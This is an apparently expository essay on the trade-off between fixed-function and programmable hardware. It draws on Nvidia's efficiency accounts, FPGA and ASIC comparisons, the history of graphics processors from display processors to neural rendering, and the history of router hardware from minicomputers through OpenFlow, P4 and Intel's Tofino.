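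Measurements of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, suggest that enlarging the matrix instruction further does little to improve energy efficiency. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that Hopper's new, larger instruction was on average only 5% more energy-efficient than the matrix instruction of the preceding Ampere generation. On the same Hopper chip, the new instruction was faster than the older type but only about two thirds as energy-efficient.

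### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Dally has also estimated how much each kind of improvement contributed to Nvidia's progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the peak inference speed of one chip rose about a thousandfold, from 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the account to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2023 | 2012 to 2024 |
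|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger chip | not listed | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | about 5,000 times |

Sparsity here means that the chip skips half the weights in a model, provided developers first set them to zero in a pattern the hardware supports. By this account, most of the gain came from fitting a programmable chip to the arithmetic of neural networks, and little came from better manufacturing.

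This is a manufacturer's account of its own products, and it uses peak speeds. The operation being counted also changed, from 32-bit arithmetic on the 2012 chip to 8-bit arithmetic on the 2023 chip. Instructions and manufacturing together account for a factor of only about 31. The remaining factor of 32 depends on AI developers using less precise numbers and removing half of a model's weights, which is possible because neural networks tolerate both.

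The first set of factors multiplies to exactly 1,000, so Dally may have calculated one of them by dividing 1,000 by the others. The 12.5 for complex instructions has some independent support in his energy table, where moving from the simple 16-bit instruction to the matrix instruction reduces energy use by a factor of 12.6, although the 12.5 is for speed.

The later account suggests that complex instructions have stopped yielding improvements, at least for now, since they added nothing between the two versions. The extra gain came from 4-bit numbers, joining two of the largest dies a factory can make into one GPU, and slightly better manufacturing. Energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold over the twelve years, so the chip's power consumption must have risen about fourfold. Number formats cannot keep halving for long after reaching 4 bits. Dally said in 2023 that there were "several orders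 of magnitude left, but it's getting harder".

### The cost of rewirable circuits

FPGAs can implement a circuit directly and need no instructions, so their flexibility brings a different kind of overhead. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) implemented the same set of designs on an FPGA and as ASICs, both for 90-nanometre manufacturing. To keep the comparison fair, they rejected any design for which the two sets of design tools produced noticeably different circuits.

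For designs that used only the FPGA's basic logic, the FPGA took 35 times as much area on average, with a range from 17 to 54. It was 3.4 times slower, or 4.6 times slower with the slowest grade of chip. It also used 14 times the dynamic power, which is the power a circuit consumes when its signals switch.

Most of the extra area is wiring. In an FPGA that Kuon and Rose had modelled earlier, the lookup tables and storage elements took up only 3.4 percent of the area, and nearly all the rest made the connections between them programmable. An ASIC needs only the equivalent of that 3.4 percent, which implies that an FPGA would be about 29 times larger, close to the measured 35 times.

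FPGA makers have narrowed the gap in much the same way as Nvidia, by adding fixed blocks to a flexible chip. In designs that used built-in multipliers and memories, the area gap fell to a factor of 18 and the power gap to a factor of 7. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every block on the chip would bring the area gap below a factor of 5. The blocks hardly improved speed, though. The estimates also count only the parts of the FPGA that a design uses, while a customer has to buy the whole chip.

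*You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz, 2018) repeated the comparison for image-recognition networks. The FPGA versions took 8.7 times the area of the ASIC versions on average and were 2.8 to 6.3 times slower. The part that performs most of the multiplications took 13 to 31 times the area. Some developers could still prefer the FPGA because networks were changing quickly. Newer designs such as ResNet had added kinds of layer that an ASIC built for earlier networks could not run.

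### The accelerator wall

A new specialised chip may beat the old one because its designers arranged the circuits better, or simply because the factory offered more and better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the two with a measure they call the chip specialisation return:

specialisation return = total gain / gain from better transistors alone

The denominator is an estimate of how much a chip could do given its size, manufacturing process, clock speed and power. It comes from a model based on the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs.

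Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, where a chip computes one fixed function, SHA-256, over and over. Between late 2012 and 2016, the number of SHA-256 computations per second per square millimetre of mining ASIC rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307. Better design contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.7, and added nothing in the last two years.

The first switch to ASICs had still brought a large gain. By the end of the period studied, mining ASICs did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as the CPU that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used as a baseline. ASICs had improved by a factor of about 600 since the first one, so the first was already about 1,000 times better than the CPU. A company gets most of the benefit of specialisation once, when it changes to a new kind of hardware, and then depends on better chip manufacturing for further progress.

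Other settled tasks followed a similar pattern. Video-decoding ASICs became up to 64 times faster, but the fastest used their transistors less effectively than the oldest chip in the comparison. GPUs became up to 16 times faster at rendering games, but their specialisation return was only 1.0 to 1.6. The exception was neural networks on FPGAs, where returns were as high as 6 within about four years because researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculation.

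This seems to conflict with Dally's account, in which manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5 in a decade. The accounts disagree partly because they attribute gains differently. If a new process lets designers fit in twice as many identical units, Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit the transistors with the gain, whereas Dally's list doesn't include the number of transistors. The tasks also differ. A Bitcoin miner must get every bit of SHA-256 right, so designers can't simplify the function. AI developers could change the computation itself, for example by moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, and still have useful models, which is partly why specialised AI hardware improved so quickly.

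A stable task is the safest to build into a circuit, but its design gains also run out soonest. Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted that all such gains would shrink when transistors stopped improving, which they assumed would happen at 5-nanometre manufacturing. For mining chips at that stage, they projected at most a further 20-fold gain in speed per unit of area and a 5-fold gain in energy efficiency. They set the end point too early, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, but the argument that a fixed function leaves designers few ways to improve doesn't depend on it.

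### When the task changes

All of these experiments compare hardware on a task chosen in advance. This favours fixed circuits, because they perform best when the task exactly matches their design, and the experiments end before the task changes.

Even a small change in the workload can remove much of an ASIC's energy advantage. In measurements by Hameed and colleagues, a job that takes 1 unit of energy on an ASIC takes 50 units on a processor with general parallel units. If 2 percent of the work later takes a form that the ASIC can't handle, the processor has to do that part. Average energy use rises to 0.98 + 1 = 1.98 units, and the ASIC's advantage falls from 50 times to about 25. If 10 percent changes, the advantage falls to about 8 times.

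A fixed test also misses improvements made after the chip is in use. According to Nvidia's figures in Dally's 2023 talk, software updates over two and a half years made existing A100 GPUs up to 2.5 times faster at training standard models. An ASIC with a fixed algorithm can't improve this way.

Such changes seem to matter a good deal to buyers. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) ranks custom ASICs highest of all hardware types for parallel performance but reports few on the market. It explains that most AI applications need to run several different models on the same hardware.

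## The history of graphics hardware

The history of graphics hardware shows this trade-off over a longer period than laboratory comparisons do. Over more than sixty years, engineers have moved the same few calculations between software and dedicated hardware, some of them several times.

### The wheel of reincarnation

T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland noticed a pattern in these moves. *On the design of display processors* (1968) describes their attempts to design a display channel, the hardware that connects a computer to its screen. Screens of the time showed glowing dots that soon faded, and the hardware behind them grew in roughly the following steps.

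1. The computer's own program plots every dot. The screen goes dark whenever the program does anything else.
2. Engineers add a circuit that reads a list of coordinates from memory and plots them over and over, which frees the computer for other work.
3. They add a jump instruction. The list can now be in several pieces, and a program can change one piece without copying the rest.
4. They add subroutines, so that one list of dots for the letter A can serve every A on the screen. The 340 display from the computer maker DEC had an option of this kind, which added three instructions, according to a paper in DECUS (1967), the proceedings of DEC's user society.
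5. They add arithmetic and conditional instructions, so that the display hardware can work out the dots of a line or a circle for itself.
6. The display hardware is now a computer, and its calculations interfere with keeping the dots lit. The engineers consider giving it a simple circuit that reads a list of coordinates, which is step 2 again.

Myer and Sutherland expanded their display processor in steps that each seemed to be an improvement, until it resembled a full computer with some graphics features. They then felt compelled to add a second processor to support it, and that one began to grow as well. They named this process the "wheel of reincarnation". By then, displays with their own processors were ordinary products. DEC sold its 339 display as a "dual processor system", in which the display processor could read the main computer's memory but not write to it.

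Myer and Sutherland eventually stopped expanding their display processor, and they identified the distance between the display and its parent computer as a key factor in the design. Machines of the period suggest why. A nearby display can share the main computer's memory and processor, so there is little reason to build a second computer into the display channel. A distant display can't share them. *Graphic 2 Overview*, on a console built at Bell Labs, describes an earlier arrangement without a local computer. Three consoles took up the entire central machine, work at one slowed the others, and none could be more than a few hundred feet away. Putting a small general-purpose computer beside the console gave its user quick responses. In either case, the designer can keep the display circuit simple after deciding where to do the general computing.

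### Geometry moves into circuits

Two months after that paper came out, *Hardware for a Three-Dimensional Display* (Sutherland, 1968) described two much more specialised circuits, a matrix multiplier and a "clipping divider", for a head-mounted display. They performed the geometry calculations that nearly all three-dimensional graphics requires. A scene consists of shapes defined by their corner points, or vertices. Although the numbers differ, the computer follows the same steps for every scene. It multiplies each vertex by a 4-by-4 matrix to rotate and move it, cuts away whatever lies outside the field of view, and scales the result to positions on the screen.

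That stability made geometry a good candidate for a mass-produced chip. *The Geometry Engine* (Clark, 1982) described a system of twelve identical chips in a row. Four multiplied points by the matrix, six clipped (one for each side of the visible space) and two scaled. A setting loaded at power-up determined each chip's job, so one design served all twelve positions, and a customer who didn't need to clip the nearest and farthest parts of a scene could leave out two chips. Together they performed 5 million floating-point operations a second and finished a point every 15 microseconds, which allows about 75 operations per point. A host processor supplied every command and number, and the chips did not fetch instructions themselves. Clark compared the system to a subroutine in hardware. He predicted that all twelve chips would eventually fit on one, and according to the graphics analyst Peddie,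 this happened within about five years.

Clark's company, Silicon Graphics, sold expensive workstations. PC games of the mid-1990s still did all their drawing on the CPU, mostly in hand-written assembly language. Graphics cards soon took over this work. A former Intel processor designer recalls in Real-Time Rendering's *Connections* (2009) getting a first job in games thanks to a software renderer, but the game required a graphics card by the time it went on sale. Mileff and Dudra explain that CPUs could not match the cards' speed, and that the industry chose speed over flexibility.

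Early graphics cards mainly filled in pixels. Nvidia's GeForce 256, released in August 1999, also took over geometry and lighting. Developers could supply the matrices and light positions but had little control over the formulas the card applied to them.

### Shaders and general computing

Early GPUs applied fixed formulas, which limited how games could look. *High-Performance Software Rasterization on GPUs* (Laine and Karras, 2011) describes the resulting pictures as "somewhat dull and standardized". A studio that wanted cloth to ripple, or light to fall in flat bands as in a cartoon, had to do the calculation on the CPU or give up the effect. Geometry processing became programmable because artists wanted effects that the fixed circuits could not produce, even though those circuits were still fast at the old ones.

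Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in early 2001, let developers replace the fixed calculations with small programs called shaders. A vertex shader runs once for every vertex and can move it or change its lighting. A pixel shader runs for every pixel and determines its colour. Developers had to write both in assembly language until Nvidia released Cg, a language modelled on C, according to *Benchmarking and Implementation of Probability-Based Simulations on Programmable Graphics Cards*. *Fast Calculation of the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram Using Graphics Processing Units* (2010) reports that the GeForce 3 had one vertex unit and four pixel units. A year later, ATI's R300 chips had up to four vertex units and eight pixel units, and could also do floating-point arithmetic and run loops.

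Shading requires a lot of arithmetic that can run in parallel, so GPU makers kept adding arithmetic units until GPUs were improving faster than CPUs, according to *The Chamomile Scheme*, an account of simulating the motion of many bodies on a GPU. Scientists who wanted to use this capacity had to express their problems as graphics. They could store a table of numbers as an image, write the calculation as a pixel shader, and read the answer from the rendered image. BrookGPU, released in 2004, was an early compiler that spared them some of this work.

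Having separate vertex and pixel units also wasted hardware. Suppose a chip has four vertex units and eight pixel units, all equally fast, and two thirds of the work in a scene is vertex work. The vertex units take a sixth of the time that a single unit would need for the whole job, and the pixel units are idle for three quarters of that time. If all twelve units could do either kind of work, they would finish in a twelfth of the time, twice as fast. The best split changes from scene to scene, so any fixed split leaves some units idle in some scenes.

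Nvidia's GeForce 8 and ATI's Radeon HD 2000 series, introduced in 2006 and 2007, used a single pool of processors for vertex and pixel shading. *Using Graphics Processors for Parallelizing Hash-based Data Carving* (2009) explains that the two kinds of shader now shared an instruction set and processing units. A processor that could do both jobs was already close to a general-purpose one. In 2007 Nvidia released the Tesla line of cards for scientific computing and CUDA, which let programmers use the processors without going through graphics. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) traces the data-centre GPUs V100, A100 and H100 back to that step. Computer games had largely paid for the development of the processors that AI researchers later adopted.

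### Larrabee

By 2008 programs controlled geometry and pixel colour, but fixed circuits still handled several stages between and after these. Intel tried to remove most of those circuits with Larrabee, a graphics chip built from many small CPU cores. The idea came partly from Michael Abrash, a games programmer who had proposed that Intel add instructions to speed up graphics software. Abrash later wrote in Game Developer that in his earlier experience software had been much slower than hardware at rasterisation, which is finding the pixels a triangle covers.

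*Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) made the case for trying again with simpler cores. It compared an Intel CPU containing two complex cores with a test design of ten simple ones, each with a unit that processed 16 numbers at once. The two designs needed about the same area and power. A simple core ran a single stream of instructions at half the peak speed of a complex one, but the ten together could do 160 parallel operations per clock cycle, compared with 8 for the Intel CPU.

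Seiler and colleagues then decided function by function what to keep in circuits, and used software wherever it was fast enough.

Intel's Larrabee processor used software for interpolation, which calculates values such as colour between a triangle's corners, because the required number format had changed. Older graphics standards required simple fixed-point numbers, which suited a small dedicated circuit, but Microsoft's DirectX 10 required 32-bit floating-point numbers, which Larrabee's cores could already produce efficiently.

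The choice between hardware and software was less clear for rasterisation. Seiler and colleagues conceded that a dedicated circuit was "unquestionably more efficient" at full load. But such a circuit puts all triangles back in order before processing them, which makes it a bottleneck when dozens of cores feed it. It also has to be large enough for peak demand, so part of it is idle the rest of the time. A software version could run on every core, and the cores could do other work when there was little to rasterise.

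Texture filtering, which blends neighbouring points of an image when the card stretches it over a surface, stayed in hardware because it would have taken 12 to 40 times longer in software. It works mostly on 8-bit numbers, which leave most of a 32-bit arithmetic unit unused, and it reads small, awkwardly placed blocks of data that is often compressed. The H.264 encoder's large advantage in hardware also came from simple operations on narrow numbers.

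Intel withdrew Larrabee as a graphics product in December 2009, before any cards went on sale, and later used the design in processors for scientific computing. The project was also late, so its withdrawal is weak evidence against software graphics. The published evidence in favour was also weak because, as Laine and Karras point out, Larrabee's performance figures came from simulations that did not account for memory bandwidth limits.

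### How much slower software rasterisation was

Laine and Karras, who worked at Nvidia, made the comparison on a real chip. They wrote a complete graphics pipeline, from triangles to finished pixels, that used only the programmable parts of Nvidia's GTX 480, then drew the same scenes on the same card with the fixed circuits. Their software followed the rules that games rely on, such as drawing triangles strictly in the order they arrive. The table shows the rendering times at 1024 by 768 pixels.

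| Scene | Average triangle, in pixels | Fixed circuits, milliseconds | Software, milliseconds | Software slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue of Buddha | 1.4 | 1.07 | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| San Miguel, with dense vegetation | 2.4 | 5.43 | 9.48 | 1.7 |
| Game, *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* | 14.1 | 0.39 | 2.31 | 6.0 |
| Game, *Call of Juarez* | 14.6 | 0.67 | 3.28 | 4.9 |
| City | 16.3 | 1.04 | 3.13 | 3.0 |

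Across all the resolutions tested, the software was about 1.5 to 8 times slower than the hardware. These figures exclude the time for complex shaders, which run on the same cores in both cases. In *Call of Juarez* the software took 2.6 milliseconds longer, about a sixth of the time available for a frame at 60 frames a second. That delay is tolerable if it allows a new effect, but hard to justify if the game would look the same either way.

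Handling data accounted for most of the gap, as it did for most of the energy used in video encoding. Laine and Karras estimated that a circuit for testing which pixels a triangle covers, the calculation that gives rasterisation its name, would have made their software only 3 to 7 percent faster. Access to the card's existing circuits for blending finished pixels into the picture would have made it up to 80 percent faster. The software also could not use the small on-chip queues that carry data between stages of the fixed pipeline, so it sent intermediate results through main memory, including 420 megabytes of triangle data for each frame of San Miguel.

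### Very small triangles

The software came closest to matching the circuits in the two scenes with the smallest triangles. GPUs shade pixels in two-by-two blocks because they compare neighbouring pixels to measure how quickly a texture changes across the surface. A triangle that covers a single pixel occupies a whole block, so three of the four calculations are wasted. Software can skip the unneeded pixels when a shader doesn't use the comparison.

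An earlier software renderer, FreePipe, had sometimes beaten the fixed circuits on large numbers of small, equally sized triangles. It gave each triangle to one thread, so when sizes varied, most threads had to wait for the few with large triangles. In the city scene at the highest resolution, FreePipe took more than a second per frame, over 700 times as long as the fixed circuits.

Epic Games put software rasterisation's narrow advantage to practical use in Nanite, part of Unreal Engine 5, which developers first tried in 2021. Nanite draws objects so detailed that many triangles are about the size of a pixel. It rasterises the small triangles in software on the GPU's programmable cores, which Epic found faster than using the fixed circuit, and sends the larger ones to the circuit. Software rasterisation had become worthwhile because artists' models now contained far smaller triangles than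 the circuit was optimised for, and the GPU had enough programmable capacity to process them.

### Ray tracing returns to circuits

Ray tracing follows the paths of light through a scene and produces more accurate reflections and shadows than rasterisation. Laine and Karras recount that researchers were already running it on GPUs in 2002 by painstakingly fitting it into the graphics pipeline, and that CUDA and similar tools later made GPU ray tracing much easier.

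Over those years, the central calculation in ray tracing became standard. The software sorts the scene's triangles into boxes within larger boxes. For each ray, it tests the largest boxes first, ignores everything inside a box that the ray misses, and tests individual triangles only in the small boxes that it hits. A single ray can require many such tests, and the method is the same in every scene. In 2018 Nvidia began selling GPUs with circuits that do only this testing. Shaders still control which rays are sent and what happens where they land.

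Nvidia built a circuit for ray tracing because the algorithm had stopped changing, which was also the reason for the Geometry Engine. But the ray-tracing circuit came after 16 years of experiments in software, and Nvidia placed it beside the programmable cores rather than in a separate system. If a game doesn't use ray tracing, the circuit is idle and the rest of the chip works as before.

### Neural rendering

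Even with these circuits, a game has time to trace only a few rays per pixel, which leaves the picture speckled with noise. Neural networks can remove most of the noise, enlarge the picture, or generate extra frames between the rendered ones. Lu argues that each additional ray improves the picture when there is no network, but adds little once a network can reconstruct a good picture from, say, 16 samples per pixel. A better network would still visibly improve the picture at that point. By Lu's threshold argument, designers should then give more of the chip to hardware that can run new networks.

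This argument rests on an example picture rather than a measurement, but recent products fit it. With Nvidia's DLSS 4, released in January 2025, a card can render a quarter of a frame's pixels, use a neural network to fill in the rest, and then generate three more frames without rendering them. Conventional rendering then supplies only one pixel in sixteen. The release also switched from a convolutional network to a transformer for enlarging pictures. Cards from 2018 could run the transformer because both kinds of network consist largely of matrix products, but Nvidia offered the three extra frames only on its new cards.

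Matrix units now do work that graphics circuits and shaders once did. A game studio or Nvidia can often change a graphical effect by replacing a neural network's weights in a software update.

### Whether it is a circle

People now use "wheel of reincarnation" in a slightly different sense from Myer and Sutherland's. In The Jargon File's glossary entry, engineers move a function from the CPU to special hardware, the hardware grows more powerful, and engineers then move the function back into the CPU, where the cycle starts again.

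Graphics has rarely gone full circle, from software on the CPU to specialised hardware and back. Geometry processing became software again in 2001, but that software runs on the GPU. In April 2009, *Connections* said that Abrash had followed rasterisation full circle, from the CPU software of the game *Quake* to Larrabee. Intel withdrew Larrabee eight months later. The clearest return to the CPU was Pixomatic, a software renderer that Abrash co-wrote in the early 2000s. It found buyers because cheap graphics chips supported features inconsistently, but it remained a niche product.

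Myer and Sutherland wrote that each trip around the wheel leads back to the simple design, plus one new general-purpose computer. The GPU is such a computer, and it has remained. *An Efficient Data Protection Architecture Based on Fragmentation and Encryption* (2018) notes that people went from describing the GPU as a fixed pipeline to describing it as a programmable engine supported by fixed-function units, which have changed over the years.

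| Function | A PC card of 1999 | A GPU of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry and lighting | Fixed circuit | Programs |
| Colour of each pixel | Fixed circuit with settings | Programs, increasingly with neural networks |
| Which pixels a triangle covers | Fixed circuit | Fixed circuit; programs for very small triangles in some games |
| Texture filtering | Fixed circuit | Fixed circuit |
| Where a ray meets the scene | Not on the card | Fixed circuit |
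| Matrix multiplication | No dedicated unit | Matrix units under program control |

Graphics functions became programmable when developers wanted to change them. They stayed in fixed hardware when developers were content with a standard result and software was much slower at producing it. Texture filtering is the best example of a function that stayed fixed, since even Larrabee's designers kept it in hardware.

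The graphics parts of a GPU are fairly described as a growing programmable core with small fixed units around it. That description is too simple for the whole chip, because the matrix units do most of the arithmetic in AI work.

Graphics also had advantages that other fields may lack. Millions of gamers bought new cards every few years, which spread the cost of each design. Drawing divides easily into parallel tasks, and a slightly wrong pixel does no harm. The history shows that a specialised processor can become a general one under these conditions, but a single case cannot show how often this happens. The dates and technical papers make the reasons for particular decisions fairly clear. The outcome might have been different if Intel had finished Larrabee on time.

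Shaders and CUDA changed who could decide what a graphics card did. In 1999, a studio that wanted a new lighting formula had to wait for the chip makers and for Microsoft, whose DirectX standard defined the card features games could use. Shaders gave studios control over the look of their own games, but Seiler and colleagues noted in 2008 that new rasterisation or texture-filtering features still required both a new chip and a new version of the standard. CUDA let anyone with an Nvidia card program it for their own purposes, including cryptocurrency miners, whose use of gaming cards Nvidia later tried to limit.

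## The history of network hardware

Network equipment has also moved between software and dedicated circuits, starting with software. A router passes packets, which are small blocks of data, between networks. Each packet begins with a header that contains the address of the destination computer. The router reads this address and looks up which of its ports leads there. It then lowers a counter that keeps lost packets from circulating forever, updates the header's checksum, and puts the packet in the queue for that port.

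The lookup is harder than finding a name in a list. A table may have one entry for all addresses beginning 10.1 and another for those beginning 10.1.7. A packet for 10.1.7.9 fits both, and the router has to use the longer match.

A router's data plane looks up each packet's destination in a table and forwards the packet. The control plane sets the contents of that table. Routers exchange messages about which networks they can reach, and routing software computes paths from these messages and changes the table when a link fails. The data plane repeats the same few steps for every packet and has only billionths of a second for each one. The control plane has far more time, but its rules are complicated and operators often want to change them.

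### From minicomputers to ASICs

At first, a router's control and forwarding planes were both programs on the same machine. Engineers at Bolt Beranek and Newman programmed the first internet routers on PDP-11 minicomputers in the mid-1970s, according to Timothy Prickett Morgan of the trade publication The Next Platform, in a 2022 interview with the networking researcher Nick McKeown. The original NSFNET, an American research network of the 1980s, used ordinary Unix computers, according to *RouteBricks* (Dobrescu, Egi and colleagues, 2009). Router makers later put general-purpose processors on custom cards, and in the late 1990s they moved forwarding into ASICs.

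As network lines got faster, software had too little time to process each packet. A 10-gigabit line carrying only 64-byte packets, the smallest size, delivers one about every 51 nanoseconds. A 2.8-gigahertz processor core runs through about 143 clock cycles in that time, but Dobrescu and colleagues found that routing one such packet took 1,512 instructions.

An ASIC can look up an address in a single cycle by using a special memory that compares the address with all its entries at once. *Forwarding Metamorphosis* (Bosshart, Gibb et al., 2013) puts the area of this memory at six to seven times that of ordinary on-chip memory for the same number of bits. The chip also works as a pipeline, so one circuit can look up a packet's address while the previous circuit reads the next packet's header.

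Owners of such equipment often had to replace the hardware to get a new feature. Network processors, an early attempt to avoid this, had dedicated circuits for the most computationally demanding steps and many small programmable cores for the rest. Programmers found them difficult because they had to manage slow memory accesses and competition between cores by hand. Bosshart and colleagues had not seen any case study of someone reprogramming a router of this type to add a new protocol. Network processors were also much slower than ASICs. McKeown's slides for a 2014 talk at the COMSNETS conference list forwarding speeds of 50 gigabits a second for a CPU, 200 for a network processor and 2,000 for an ASIC.

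### A router made of servers

Dobrescu and colleagues tried to move packet processing back to the CPU, much as in the wheel of reincarnation. They built a router from four ordinary servers, each with one external 10-gigabit line, and did all the processing in software. A server sent most packets straight to the server with the right outgoing line. When that path was full, it sent some through a third server. With this design, each server had to handle only two to three times the traffic of its own line, however many servers the router had.

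The first test measured how fast a single eight-core server could work. The real traffic in the table is a recording from Abilene, an American research network.

| Task | Instructions per smallest packet | Speed with smallest packets, gigabits a second | Speed with real traffic, gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving packets between fixed ports | 1,033 | 9.7 | 24.6 |
| Full routing | 1,512 | 6.35 | 24.6 |
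| Encryption | 14,221 | 1.4 | 4.45 |

Here too, most of the software overhead came from moving data. About two thirds of the instructions for routing a packet went into getting it in and out of the machine, and the rest dealt with its address and header. Real traffic was easier to route because its packets were larger on average, so each gigabit contained fewer headers. The 24.6 figure was the most traffic the server's network cards could deliver.

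The four servers routed the recorded traffic at 35 gigabits a second, but managed only 12 with the smallest packets. They used 2.6 kilowatts, compared with 1.6 for a commercial router of similar capacity. The parts cost $14,500 and the commercial router sold for $70,000, although a list price also covers development, support and profit. Dobrescu and colleagues concluded that software routers could do far more than people expected. But the largest routers of the time handled up to 92 terabits a second, more than 2,600 times as much as the prototype.

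### OpenFlow

*OpenFlow* (McKeown, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) proposed making a switch's forwarding decisions programmable while leaving its fast circuits unchanged, so that researchers could test new routing methods on campus networks. A PC was easy to program but struggled to exceed one gigabit a second. The switches in a college wiring closet handled over 100, but their makers didn't let outsiders program them. McKeown and colleagues attributed this partly to fear that experiments would crash networks, and partly to open platforms making it easier for competitors to enter the market.

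Before OpenFlow, most switches already contained a flow table, which matched packet headers against stored entries to run firewalls or collect statistics. OpenFlow defined a standard way for an outside computer, the controller, to add and remove entries. When a switch receives the first packet of a new connection and has no matching entry, it sends the packet to the controller. The controller's software chooses a path and writes an entry into every switch along it. The switches then forward the remaining packets at full speed without sending them to the controller.

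The division works because decisions are much rarer than packets. In tests of an earlier system, a cheap desktop PC could handle over 10,000 new connections a second, which McKeown and colleagues considered enough for a large campus.

OpenFlow deliberately limited what the controller could request. A basic switch had to recognise ten header fields and could forward a packet to a port, send it to the controller or drop it. These limits let manufacturers add OpenFlow to existing chips without revealing the internal workings.

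Software controllers left the data plane as rigid as before. According to Bosshart and colleagues, switch chips of the time had four to eight tables whose sizes and order were fixed at the factory. A network owner with many addresses and few firewall rules could not use the spare firewall memory for addresses. Controllers also could not make existing chips read the header fields added by new protocols such as VXLAN, which lets many virtual networks share one physical network.

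### A programmable switch chip

Bosshart and colleagues designed a chip that removed these limits. Software configures the chip's parser with the start and end of each header field. The fields then pass through 32 stages, each of which looks up some of the fields in its tables and carries out the matching entry's action, such as changing a field, increasing a count or choosing a port. Software also divides the memory among the tables, so the same chip can serve as a router with a large address table or a firewall with a large rule table.

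They estimated how much of the chip's area was there only because of programmability.

| Part of the chip | Share of area | Share due to programmability |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output, packet buffer, control processor | 37.0% | 0% |
| Match tables and their logic | 54.3% | 8.0% |
| Circuits that carry out actions | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Circuits that take headers apart and reassemble them | 1.3% | 0.7% |
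| Total | 100% | 14.2% |

A detailed design study for a 640-gigabit switch estimated that a fixed chip would be 14.2 percent smaller than the programmable one, which makes the programmable chip about 17 percent larger than the fixed one. The study put the extra power at 12.4 percent. The team did not make the chip.

The figure is far smaller than the 500-fold energy gap between a processor and a video encoder. One reason is that a switch chip consists mostly of memory and external connections, which a fixed design also needs. *Programmable Data Plane at Terabit Speeds* (Gurevich, 2017) puts packet-processing logic at about 20 percent of the chip's area, so doubling that logic would make the chip only a fifth larger. Intel's slides for Hot Chips (2020), a chip-design conference, give a similar 20 to 25 percent.

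The chip is also programmable only within a narrow domain. It cannot edit the body of a packet or search it for patterns, and a program has to fit into a fixed number of stages. An FPGA would be more flexible but less efficient. The largest one that Bosshart and colleagues considered had about a tenth of their chip's memory and cost over $10,000, ten times the chip's expected price.

In 2014 Bosshart, McKeown and colleagues published P4, a language for describing what such a chip should do. The programmer defines the headers, table layouts and possible actions. A compiler fits the program to a particular chip, and the control plane fills in the tables while the network is running. *Extensions to BIER Tree Engineering (BIER-TE) for Large Multicast Domains* (2024) describes how programmers work around the hardware's limits. When a packet needs more processing than one pass through the pipeline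 allows, the chip can send it through again via an internal port, which uses some of the chip's capacity.

### What became of Tofino

Barefoot Networks, a start-up that McKeown co-founded, turned the design into a product. Its 2016 Tofino chip handled 6.5 terabits a second. McKeown told Morgan that Tofino matched the speed, area and power of the Tomahawk 2, a fixed-function chip that market leader Broadcom released almost the same month. McKeown was running Intel's networking business by the time he said this and had an interest in making the claim, but it agrees with the 2013 estimate. The conventional wisdom, according to Gurevich's slides for Barefoot, had been that programmable switches were 10 to 100 times slower than fixed ones.

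Intel bought Barefoot in June 2019 and brought out Tofino 2, with twice the capacity. The Next Platform expected Intel to use the chips' programmability to take over some of the data exchange in AI and scientific computing. Intel stopped developing new Tofino chips in January 2023. In August 2024 it announced that it would discontinue the existing ones, with last orders in October and last deliveries in February 2025 (Intel, 2024). *Intel's Tofino P4 Software is Now Open Source* (Chatterjee, 2025) announced the release of the compiler and other tools in January 2025, when customers could no longer order the chip.

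Intel explained the decision as a way to save money. In remarks that Converge Digest published, chief executive Pat Gelsinger listed it among measures to save $3 billion in 2023. McKeown had admitted in the interview with Morgan that Tofino fell behind Broadcom after the purchase. Large customers replace switches to get more bandwidth, so a programmable chip that is a generation late is hard to sell. *Affordable HPC* (2024) mentions market uncertainty and prices of up to $50,000 for a programmable switch.

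*Why Gelsinger was wrong for Intel* (2024), written from the viewpoint of a customer, the server maker Oxide, blames Intel's management. Oxide had built its switch around Tofino and found the benefits of programmability "enormous", but had worried from the start that Intel would drop the chip, as it had dropped many products outside its main line of processors. The essay also criticises Tofino's instruction set and software as needlessly proprietary. Oxide later chose a programmable chip from Xsight Labs.

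None of these explanations is that programmability made the chip too slow or too large, but technical parity was not enough to keep Tofino on the market. If most buyers use only standard features, a programmable chip has to compete on speed and price like any other, and Broadcom had far greater sales to fund each new generation. McKeown (2023), in *Intel's commitment to P4*, reported that a quarter of the papers at the leading networking conference of 2022 used P4 in some way, but this measures interest among researchers rather than buyers.

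Researchers still use the old chips. *The Power of Indirection* (2026) describes a prototype with two first-generation Tofinos, one of which imitates a different kind of switch. Other programmable switches remain on sale, and *Compact Data Structures for Network Telemetry* (2023) lists models from Broadcom, Juniper, Aruba and Xsight.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, gives the best-known rule for deciding where in a network a function should be. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet on every link, but a disk, a program or a router's memory can still corrupt the data between checks. The receiving computer therefore has to check the whole file anyway, and checks inside the network only save time by catching some errors earlier.

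Under the end-to-end argument, designers should put a function in the programs at the two ends if only those programs have the knowledge to perform it completely. They can add a partial version inside the network to improve performance, provided the ends do not depend on it for correctness. The rule favours simple networks. It also means that functions likely to change run as software on computers that their owners can update.

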